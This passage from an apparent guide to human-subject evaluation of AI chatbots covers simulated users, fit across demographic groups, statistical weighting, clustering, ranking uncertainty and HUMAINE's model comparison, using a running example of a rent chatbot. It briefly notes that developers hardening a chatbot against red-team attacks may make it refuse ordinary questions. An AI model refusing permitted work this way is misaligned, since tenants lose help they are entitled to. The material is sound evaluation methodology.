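Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared each simulator's index with its model's score on Chatbot Arena. The two scores rose together among OpenAI's models but not reliably in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the later and more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

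A likely reason is that companies train these models to be clear, polite and helpful, unlike many customers. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had already found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users.

Evaluators can't assume that telling the simulator to act more like a person will make it more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share that expressed doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and frustration did not increase. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

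The human data also has weaknesses. The participants were playing a role, lived in one country and mostly spoke English as their first language. The researchers also kept only sessions that GPT-5 rated as careful in both the role-play and the questionnaire. In a check of 51 sessions, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This filter removes people who cheat, but it may also remove people who are impatient or distracted. If so, the gap between simulators and real customers is wider than reported.

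### Predicting survey answers

Stronger models do better at a related task, predicting how a group of people will answer a survey question. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality, answered by people from more than 130 countries. They asked 45 models what share of a given population would choose each answer.

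A score of 100 means the model predicted the shares exactly, and 0 means it did no better than giving every answer an equal share. Suppose 80% of people choose yes and 20% choose no. A model that predicts 70% and 30% is wrong by 10 points on each answer, while an even split is wrong by 30. The model has removed two-thirds of the error, so it scores 67.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and nine of the 45 scored below 0. Larger models generally scored higher, and scores correlated closely (0.939) with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. These models are now old, so current ones may well do better. But Hu and colleagues also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant improved predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them where people are divided, a problem that greater size may not solve. Models also had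 particular trouble predicting the answers of some groups, especially religious and ideological ones.

These findings are compatible with the results from τ-bench. A model that knows enough about tenants could predict that 30% of them would misread a letter, but to play one of those tenants, it would have to misread the letter convincingly and maintain the misunderstanding for several messages, even when the chatbot's reply makes the right answer obvious. A good score on SimBench is therefore weak evidence that a model can stand in for a chatbot's users.

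### Training simulators to be less cooperative

If training as an assistant makes models too cooperative, training them on what users write might help. Naous and colleagues built User Language Models for this purpose. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that one of them, UserLM, was trained on the user's side of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. When models of this kind played the user in coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's performance fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

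Naous and colleagues take this fall as a sign of greater realism, but a confused simulator can also make an assistant fail. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index. It put nearly twice as many names and reference numbers in each message as people did, and sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Agents did worse with each of the four specialised simulators than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex roles.

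One way to make simulated users realistic without confusing the results is to keep the task possible. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) describes simulated users who behave awkwardly but still give the agent all the information it needs. The researchers checked how reliably the simulator passed on that information and had nine annotators judge whether the awkward behaviour was realistic. If an agent fails with such a user, missing information is less likely to be the cause.

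For *MIMESIS*, Phan and colleagues at Meta started with 2,155 conversations whose users had reported why they wrote their messages and what they thought of the replies. GPT-5.6 searched these for difficult user behaviour and sorted the results into 13 types. The most common, at about 41% of cases, was judging a reply by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress and not answering the assistant's questions. The researchers then rewarded their user simulator for showing a chosen behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment.

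On τ-bench, every simulator trained to simulate users came within 10.3 percentage points of the human success rate, while every ordinary model was at least 14.9 points away. This suggests that training can help where a persona prompt failed, although the comparison relies on the same human figure of 63.6%. Phan and colleagues report a version of the User-Sim Index that leaves out the ratings, so their scores cannot be compared with DeepSeek's 76.0. Their evidence that the simulator is useful for training agents comes from tests with nine other simulators, not with people.

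### A worse fit for some groups

A simulator can resemble the average user but still misrepresent particular groups. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Simulation*, using τ-bench's shopping tasks and a GPT-4o agent.

They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore have reported an improvement of almost 9 points just by switching simulators.

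For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English in three age bands. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people, who did four tasks each. The calibration error is calculated as before but reported here in percentage points.

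| Participants aged 18 to 34, from best to worst fit | Calibration error | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 points | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 points | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 points | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 points | 46.2% |
| United States, African American English | 18.9 points | 41.0% |

The simulator matched speakers of African American English and Indian participants least closely. The agent's success rate did not differ statistically significantly between countries, but it did between the two American groups. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. Since one group was entirely White and the other entirely Black, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between them.

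Part of the calibration error probably comes from how the researchers measured task difficulty. They ran each task five times with a simulated customer, then compared people's results with those same five runs. A task on which the agent really succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵) and being counted as a 0% task. People would then seem to do surprisingly well on it, even if the simulator imitated them perfectly. This error doesn't easily explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs.

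Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was more often responsible, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who read only the simulated failures might focus on correcting the agent's actions when real customers needed clearer questions.

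Adjusting the simulator improved its fit for some groups and worsened it for others. Telling it to be less polite reduced the calibration error for African American English speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but increased it for Standard American English speakers and Nigerians. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai improved the fit for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi worsened the fit for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. The housing office therefore can't assume that telling the simulator "you speak limited English" will produce a realistic tenant.

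### How similar averages can hide a poor match

In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent's average success was 50% with simulated customers and 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error for these speakers was 11.7 points.

As a simpler example, suppose the housing office tests an early version of its chatbot on 100 cases, 60 easier and 40 harder, with both simulated tenants and human testers.

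| Cases | Number | Success with simulator | Success with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 60 | 80% | 65% | 15 points too high |
| Harder | 40 | 30% | 45% | 15 points too low |
| All | 100 | 60% | 57% | 3 points too high |

The averages are (0.6 × 80%) + (0.4 × 30%) = 60% for the simulator and (0.6 × 65%) + (0.4 × 45%) = 57% for people. The calibration error ignores the direction of each difference:

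0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.15

The 3-point gap doesn't show that the simulator is good enough for the office to use, because the close match depends on the current mix of cases. If a change in the law meant that 80% of tenants had harder cases, the simulator would predict 40% success, while people would succeed 49% of the time. Even with the current mix, the simulator could mislead the developers, because it makes the easier cases look nearly solved when a third of people still get them wrong.

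Even a good simulator rarely has a calibration error of zero, because chance differences between samples add to the error and can't cancel out. This is partly why the error between separate batches of people in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study was 0.081. Where possible, evaluators should randomly split their human participants into two halves and calculate the error between them, to see how much of the simulator's error might be chance.

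### Why a published score is not enough

Choosing a simulator with a high published score may not spare the office this work, because such scores can miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested this by planting ten faults in simulated users, including approving broken work, favouring a particular agent and pursuing the wrong goal. The behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. Three other sets of measures detected five or six, and the researchers' own set detected all ten.

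The researchers chose the faults themselves, and counted a fault as detected if any one measure in a set reacted to it. They also all list an affiliation with Arena, which collects human votes. But they do report a failure of their own measures. Cutting conversations short, one of the faults, raised some of the realism scores because it partly offset the simulator's tendency to talk for longer than people did.

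They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best at everything. The simulator that ranked nine agents most accurately had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ranking based on real users' reactions, which means it put 6 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order if there were no ties.

A simulator may also break its instructions without affecting the final score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of successful runs on τ-bench tasks contained such a breach. In the rent test, a simulated tenant might invent a payslip and still reach the correct next step, so the office should read some successful transcripts as well as the failures.

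### Mixing people and simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every subject. The housing office already has suitable human data, because its main test includes 400 people from each group. It runs the simulator on the same cases with the same version of the chatbot, using a separate persona for each group and enough runs to keep the simulator's sampling error small. The human sessions have to be genuine, because participants who secretly used AI would make the simulator look more realistic than it is.

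Next, the office compares the results by difficulty and by group. Its housing advisers, who haven't seen the results, classify questions about missing documents and eligibility as easier, and those about refusals and eviction notices as harder. This avoids using the simulated runs to sort the cases when the office wants to check those runs. Each group has 250 people with easier cases and 150 with harder ones, which gives margins of error of about 5 and 7 points, respectively.

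The office decides in advance to rely on the simulator only where the gap between its success rate and people's, including the margin of error, stays within 10 points in either direction. The invented results below show the simulator's rate minus people's.

| Group | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Regular chatbot users fluent in English | +2 ± 5: use | −2 ± 7: use |
| Occasional chatbot users fluent in English | +4 ± 5: use | +9 ± 7: do not use |
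| Chatbot users with limited English | +11 ± 5: do not use | +16 ± 7: do not use |
| People who have never used a chatbot | +9 ± 5: do not use | +18 ± 7: do not use |

In the three cells that pass, the office can use simulated tenants to check whether a routine update has broken something. A tolerance of 10 points is too wide to show that the chatbot meets the 80% pass mark, so the office still needs human testers to decide whether to release it. If the office rewrites the personas to reduce the other gaps, it has to test the new personas against human sessions that it didn't use for the rewriting. Otherwise, it may only have fitted the simulator to one set of conversations.

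A failed test with a simulated tenant can still reveal a fault in the chatbot, such as a deadline that is wrong no matter who asks. But the office can't infer how often real tenants would be given that wrong deadline, and it can't treat a run with no failures as reassurance. Simulated failures also don't always carry over to people. In *Lost in Simulation*, American participants succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks that the simulated customers had always failed.

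The office repeats the comparison whenever it changes the model behind the chatbot, the model behind the simulator or either one's instructions, because even small changes can matter. When Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. They had also considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025. A simulator built on a downloadable model avoids such forced changes, because the office can keep the same copy. A recheck with 100 people from each group costs £1,200 in payments. At an 80% success rate, the margin of error for each group is about 8 percentage points, so the recheck would reveal a large shift in one group but could miss a small one.

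## Analysing results across different groups of people

The housing office has finished its main test, in which 400 people from each of four groups worked through one case each with the chatbot. The invented results are well below the pass marks of 80% overall and 70% in every group.

| Group | Share of tenants | Chose the right step | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular chatbot users fluent in English | 45% | 62% | ±4.8 points |
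| Occasional chatbot users fluent in English | 20% | 55% | ±4.9 points |
| Chatbot users with limited English | 25% | 44% | ±4.9 points |
| People who have never used a chatbot | 10% | 40% | ±4.8 points |
| All tenants, weighted by share | 100% | 53.9% | ±2.7 points |

The chatbot clearly isn't ready for release, but the office needs to know how many tenants it would fail, who they are and which differences between groups might be due to chance. The developers will use the answers to decide what to change.

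### Weighting the groups

A plain average of the four success rates is about 50%. It is too low because it counts newcomers to chatbots as a quarter of tenants when they are only a tenth. Post-stratification multiplies each group's result by its share of tenants instead:

(0.45 × 62%) + (0.20 × 55%) + (0.25 × 44%) + (0.10 × 40%) = 53.9%

The margin of error uses the same shares, squared, along with the chance variation in each group of 400:

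1.96 × √((0.45² × 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.20² × 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.25² × 0.44 × 0.56 + 0.10² × 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ 400) ≈ 2.7 points

Suppose the office had instead accepted the first 1,600 people to answer an online advertisement, and 80% were regular users, 10% occasional users, 7% people with limited English and 3% newcomers. If each group's success rate had stayed the same, the office would have reported about 59.4%, which is 5.5 points too high and twice the margin of error. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would not reduce the overestimate.

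The office could reweight such a sample if it had asked everyone the screening questions. But the sample would include only 48 newcomers, so their success rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and reweighting would raise the overall margin to 3.3 points. Weighting also assumes that the newcomers who answered the advertisement resemble those who didn't, which is doubtful when the advertisement appears only online.

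The shares are estimates too. If 35% of tenants had limited English and only 35% were fluent regular users, the weighted result would be 52.1%. The office publishes the shares it used so that anyone with better figures can recalculate the result.

### Why the office publishes every group's result

Newcomers have so little weight that the average barely reflects their results. If none of them had succeeded, the overall rate would have fallen only from 53.9% to 49.9%. A new version of the chatbot could even raise the average while serving newcomers worse. If the success rate rose by 10 points for regular users and fell by 20 for newcomers, the average would rise by 2.5 points, which would look like progress in a report that gave only the average.

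The group results also help the office decide what to do. Because the chatbot does worst with newcomers and people with limited English, the developers should look at how it asks questions and words deadlines. If it had failed everyone equally, it might have needed better information about the rules instead. The office might also keep more advisers on the phone line for these tenants. The results don't explain the gaps, though, so the developers still have to read the transcripts.

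### When one person does several tasks

Each participant did one case, so the office could treat the 1,600 results as independent. If it had given everyone three cases, it would have had 4,800 results, but someone who reads letters carefully would probably do well on all three. Their second and third results would therefore add less information than results from two new people.

The standard correction uses the correlation between results from the same person. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines this as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. With a correlation of 0.3, the correction, called the design effect, is:

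design effect = 1 + (tasks per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6

Dividing the 4,800 cases by the design effect of 1.6 gives an effective sample of 3,000. The overall margin of error would be about 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 points if each person completed only one case. An analyst who ignored the correlation between cases from the same person would report 1.6 points, which is too low. If that correlation were 1, the design effect would be 3, and the extra cases would not reduce the margin of error at all.

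If payment depends only on time, 4,800 people with one case each cost the same as 1,600 people with three, but provide more information. Repeated cases make more sense when people are hard to find, as newcomers are. But people stop being newcomers after one conversation, so the office would have to analyse their first case separately.

Ignoring that the same person did several tasks can cause only a small error. Anglin simulated a study with about three texts per person and a within-person correlation of about 0.1. The 95% intervals calculated without accounting for who wrote each text contained the true value about 92% of the time. The error grows quickly with more tasks per person. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with the same correlation and 25 results per cluster, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of results.

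Analysts can also use a cluster bootstrap, which avoids estimating the correlation. They draw people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, keep all the results from each person drawn, and recalculate the success rate. They repeat the draw and calculation perhaps 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of these rates. For the rent test, they would draw 400 people from each group every time. In Anglin's simulations, a slightly adjusted version worked well with three texts per person, but its intervals were too narrow with 30 texts from each of 20 people.

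Clustering can also come from the test material. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies a similar correction to benchmark questions that come in groups. The rent test has this problem even with one case per person, because many participants work on the same case. Suppose the office wrote 40 cases and 40 people tried each one. Even a correlation of 0.02 between the results of people with the same case would give a design effect of 1.78 and raise the margin of error from 2.7 to about 3.6 points. The smaller margin applies to how well tenants would do on these 40 cases, while the larger one is a better guide to how they would do on new cases of the same kind.

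The choice of what to treat as an independent unit can change how clearly models can be ranked. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When they treated every answer as independent, they could clearly separate all the models. But when they treated each subject as one unit, to account for how results might differ on new subjects, they could no longer clearly separate several of the models, and any of three could have ranked fourth.

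### HUMAINE's comparison of 28 models

The rent test has an answer key, but many tests ask people which of two models they prefer. If different groups prefer different models, analysts have to separate a model's general appeal from its appeal to the people who happened to judge it. HUMAINE, the comparison run by the panel company Prolific, is a detailed example.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 23,404 participants compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them from the United States and the United Kingdom in 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Each person belonged to several strata. Participants chose their own topic and wrote to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns, with a median of six. A language model issued warnings for careless messages, and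 the researchers removed anyone who received three (less than 1.6% of the sample).

Participants then answered five questions, choosing one model or a tie each time. The questions covered how well the models did the task, how they communicated, how smoothly they adapted, how trustworthy and safe they seemed, and which was better overall. The first four came from a pilot in which 514 people rated models on 30 qualities. Many ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers combined them.

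Every message went to both models, which kept the conversations comparable, but a follow-up may suit only one of them. If Model A asks when a letter arrived and Model B doesn't, the participant's answer still goes to both, so Model B benefits from information it didn't ask for. The housing office should not copy this feature, because asking for missing facts is one of the main things its chatbot has to do well.

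### How HUMAINE turns choices into scores

HUMAINE extends the Bradley–Terry model, the method behind Arena's scores, to include ties and differences between groups. For each of the five questions, every model has a baseline skill. It also has an adjustment for each group, which is positive if the group likes the model more than other groups do. Model A's advantage over Model B with a particular participant is:

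advantage = (A's skill − B's skill) + (A's group adjustments − B's group adjustments) ÷ √3

The group adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics are added together, then divided by √3 to keep the total on the same scale as a single adjustment. Suppose model A's skill is 0.2 higher than model B's, and A's adjustments for a young Hispanic Democrat add up to 0.17 more than B's. A's advantage with that participant is 0.2 + 0.17 ÷ 1.73, or about 0.3.

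The next step converts the advantage into the chances of a win, a tie and a loss. It uses a tie parameter, which is larger for questions on which people often can't choose. The three outcomes have these weights:

A wins: e^0.3 ≈ 1.35

Tie: the tie parameter

B wins: e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74

Dividing each weight by the total gives its probability.

| Tie parameter | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
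| 0.23 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| 3.9 | 23% | 65% | 12% |

In both rows, A wins about 65% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. But only 35% of comparisons produce a winner with the larger parameter, compared with 90% with the smaller one, so researchers using the larger parameter need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to collect the same number of decisive votes.

Some groups supply few comparisons, and their results could be extreme by chance. HUMAINE therefore uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average. The move is larger when the group is small or when groups generally differ little. Success rates make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose groups typically differ from an average of 54% by about 5 points, and one group scores 34%. If it has 25 people, its typical chance error is about 10 points:

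weight on the group's own result = 5² ÷ (5² + 10²) = 0.2

estimate = 54% − 0.2 × 20 points = 50%

With 400 people, the chance error would be about 2.5 points, the weight 0.8 and the estimate 38%. Partial pooling reduces false alarms about small groups, but it can hide a real problem. If the chatbot really fails two-thirds of the people in that small group, the 50% estimate is far too optimistic. A report that uses partial pooling should also give the raw counts.

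HUMAINE estimates the typical spread between groups from the data, although it starts from the assumption that the spread is small. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a related framework, HiBayES, for analysing test results with several layers, such as repeated questions within subjects. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit statistical models.

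Finally, HUMAINE weights each group's adjustment by that group's share of the population and adds the results to the baseline skill. The researchers call these census weights, but neither country's census covers politics, so the political shares must come from another source. A model's score is its expected number of points from one contest against each of its 27 rivals, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The analysis produces many plausible sets of skills, and a model's probability of being the best is the share of sets in which it comes first.

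### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Further down the ranking, many models had scores too close to tell apart. All of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the findings about groups and questions.

Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

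Some of this movement must be chance, because a small change in score can move a model several places when its rivals are close. But the strata were of roughly similar size, so chance should affect all three characteristics to a similar extent. The finding that age matters more than ethnicity or politics is therefore more certain than the estimate that age moves a model by 2.8 places. Prolific acknowledges in *HUMAINE*, its account of an earlier round with 27 models, that group differences were not large enough to "fundamentally alter the top-level rankings", so a buyer who wanted only the most popular model would have chosen the same one without the group results.

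Participants chose a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when they judged the models overall. Prolific suggests that the leading models may be about equally safe, or that the question often didn't apply. The second explanation seems likely for many conversations, because people mostly asked for information on subjects such as sport and cooking and had little reason to think about ethics. To compare models on safety, evaluators need to give participants tasks in which an unsafe answer is possible.

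### How far HUMAINE's results extend

The published results cover only the UK and the US. Prolific has since widened the pool to include people from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, according to its *Beyond Technical Evals*. The conversations were also short, so they can't show whether people would still prefer the same model after a month.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and whose customers include AI laboratories. The company benefits if people believe that carefully recruited panels give better answers than open comparison sites. But it has published the dataset, and outside researchers have reanalysed it.

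HUMAINE also assumes that group effects add up, so that being over 55 changes a person's preferences by the same amount whatever their politics. The researchers checked this with tie rates. In the United States, combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups defined by both. In the UK, combinations of politics and ethnicity accounted for 49.7%, and the tie rate for one combination differed from the additive prediction by 8.5 points.

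That last figure is weak evidence against the assumption, because some of the UK combinations were tiny. For example, only 26 comparisons came from Black supporters of Reform UK. With a tie rate of 10%, a group of that size has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A more basic weakness is that tie rates can't fully test an assumption about preferences, since two groups can choose ties equally often and still prefer different models.

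### Small groups that overlap

When researchers group participants by several characteristics at once, each group soon has too few people. In HUMAINE, groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics had a median of 105 comparisons to cover 28 models, and nearly half had fewer than 100.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and Dudík (2024) suggest estimating results for a small group partly from larger groups that share its characteristics. They found this considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for the smallest groups. They also test whether a simple structure, such as adding up the effects of each characteristic, fits the data well enough.

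The housing office can use this idea for older tenants (65 or over) with limited English. Suppose 20 of the 60 it recruited (33%) chose the right step, compared with 156 of the 340 younger people with limited English (46%). That gap of 13 points has a margin of error of about 13, so it could just about be chance. Suppose also that the gap between older and younger people in the other three groups is 10 points, give or take 8. If the office assumes that age has the same effect in every group, it can combine the two estimates into a gap of about 11 points, give or take 7, so older tenants do seem to need more help.

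The office can't tell from these data whether age matters more for people with limited English. The two gaps differ by only about 3 points, with a margin of error of about 15. The office would have to recruit many more older people with limited English to answer this.

### Correcting for many comparisons

With four groups, the office can make six comparisons between pairs of groups, and each one is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Holm's correction limits the chance of making even one such mistake to 5%. The office calculates a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did equally well. It then compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 6, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

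| Groups compared | Gap | p-value | Must be no more than | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users and newcomers | 22 points | under 0.0001 | 0.0083 | Different |
| Regular users and limited English | 18 points | under 0.0001 | 0.0100 | Different |
| Occasional users and newcomers | 15 points | under 0.0001 | 0.0125 | Different |
| Occasional users and limited English | 11 points | 0.0019 | 0.0167 | Different |
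| Regular and occasional users | 7 points | 0.045 | 0.0250 | Uncertain |
| Limited English and newcomers | 4 points | 0.25 | Not tested | Uncertain |

If the office had planned only the fifth comparison, it would have reported a difference between regular and occasional users, but it can't do so after the correction. The two groups may still differ, because the correction reduces false positives but also makes real differences harder to detect.

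The problem is much larger for a leaderboard. HUMAINE's 28 models form 378 pairs, which makes 41,580 possible comparisons across five questions and 22 strata. If no real differences existed, testing each comparison at the 5% level would still produce about 2,000 false positives. Partial pooling reduces the number of extreme results, but a search through this many comparisons will probably still turn up a striking gap.

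Neuhof and Benjamini use the corrected comparisons to give each model a range of possible ranks:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models shown to be better

worst possible rank = total number of models − number shown to be worse

If a model is one of 28, with 3 demonstrably better and 15 demonstrably worse, it ranks somewhere from 4th to 13th. Analysts could also set a minimum difference that matters, such as 2 percentage points, because a large test can detect gaps too small for any user to notice.

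A simpler approach is to resample the data many times and record how each model's rank varies, but the resulting ranges can miss the true ranks when models are equally good. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), ranges from resampling contained the true ranks only about 66% of the time when some models tied, compared with about 98% for ranges from corrected comparisons.

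The correction works only if the underlying comparisons account for clustering. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each project as a cluster reduced this to 3.5%.

Evaluators can also reach wrong conclusions by repeatedly checking results as they arrive. If the office looked every evening and stopped as soon as the chatbot seemed to pass, each check would give the chatbot another chance to pass by luck. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops ranges of ranks that remain valid however often someone checks a leaderboard. HUMAINE adds another complication because its software used earlier results to choose which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected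 Human Feedback* (2026) develops ranges for data collected this way.

### When groups prefer different models

More votes make a ranking more precise, but they don't remove differences in preference between groups. Suppose 60% of English speakers and 35% of other users prefer Model A to Model B. If 80% of voters write in English, Model A wins with 55% of the votes. If only half do, it loses with 47.5%. Each group's preferences are the same in both cases, and both results are correct for the people who voted.

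*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* looked for such reversals among Arena's language groups. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, if two voters came from different language groups, there was a 42% to 47% chance that the majorities of their groups preferred opposite models. For example, people who wrote in other languages were much more likely than those who wrote in English to prefer Gemini 2.0 Flash to Anthropic's Opus 4 Thinking, although Opus was stronger overall. These were the most extreme of many pairs, so chance probably inflated the figures.

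The researchers propose replacing the single ranking with a set of models, each with a probability of selection. They choose the probabilities to protect the group that the selection would serve worst. When applied to all the Arena votes together, the ordinary version of this method selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The protective version divided the probability among four models, which raised the win rate for the worst-served language group and modestly lowered it for the best-served ones. This is useful for a company that can offer several models, but an office that can buy only one still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

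### How few votes can change a ranking

A ranking can also depend on a handful of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect.

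| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions, expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 above another. In those votes, the version that moved up had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected losses like these lower a score the most, so a few odd votes can change the ranking.

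This result is less worrying than it sounds because Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the most damaging votes. Losing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The two versions of GPT-4 were also nearly tied, so ranking them joint first would have been accurate with or without those votes. Rankings based on basketball results are nearly as sensitive, even though nobody disputes who won each game. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. It also compared only six models, which may have left a wider gap at the top.

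Careless or dishonest votes are a more practical concern. Huang and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. In another, a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

The housing office can run a similar check on its own decision by asking how many outcomes would have to change for the chatbot to reach 80%. Regular users each carry the most weight, and changing one of their failures to a success raises the overall rate by 0.45 ÷ 400, or about 0.11 percentage points. If all 152 regular users who failed had succeeded, the office would still need 144 more successes among people with limited English. So at least 296 of the 1,600 outcomes would have to be wrong, and the chatbot would still miss the 70% minimum in the other two groups.

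## Combining field tests with benchmarks, red teaming and monitoring

The rent chatbot failed its field test by a wide margin, so its developers will have to revise it, probably several times. Paying 1,600 people to test each revision would cost £4,800 per test, and cheaper methods can find many faults. The housing office therefore uses those methods first and saves large field tests for versions that have a real chance of passing.

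### Which question each method answers

| Method, in order of use | Question | What the office does | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Does the chatbot know the rules? | Runs 200 fixed questions against an answer key | Fewer than 95% correct |
| Red teaming | What is the worst that a determined person can make it do? | Has six people attack it for two days | Any leak of a tenant's record, or advice to ignore an eviction notice |
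| Simulated field test | How often do ordinary tenants choose the right step? | Recruits 400 people from each of four groups | Under 80% overall or under 70% in any group |
| Staged release and monitoring | What happens to real tenants that nobody foresaw? | Offers the chatbot to a few tenants, then to more | More missed deadlines, or any serious harm |

The benchmark comes first because it costs little and the office can repeat it whenever it likes. A chatbot that can't state the 14-day limit correctly will fail tenants however they phrase their questions, and the office doesn't need to pay participants to find that out. A chatbot that scores well still needs the next test, because the version that failed in the field had answered 192 of the 200 benchmark questions correctly (96%). The Oxford study found a similar gap between what models could answer on their own and what people got from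 them.

Red teaming comes next, partly to protect participants from the worst replies and partly because it tends to lead to changes in the chatbot. If developers respond to an attack by making the chatbot more cautious, it may start refusing ordinary questions, and a field test of the earlier version would miss this. Staged release comes last because mistakes at that point affect tenants who could lose their homes.

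### The ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA pilot applied field tests, benchmarks and red teaming to the same applications. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Developers could enter one or more of three proxy scenarios, but each application had to go through all three levels of testing. In the level closest to a benchmark, which NIST calls "model testing", a script sends prepared prompts and trained annotators judge the replies.

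| Scenario | Risk it stands in for | Model testing script | Red teamers' aim | Field testers' aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Release of private or dangerous information | 3 prompts about *Friends* | Extract a plot twist, or make the application withhold harmless facts | Learn about a series without spoilers |
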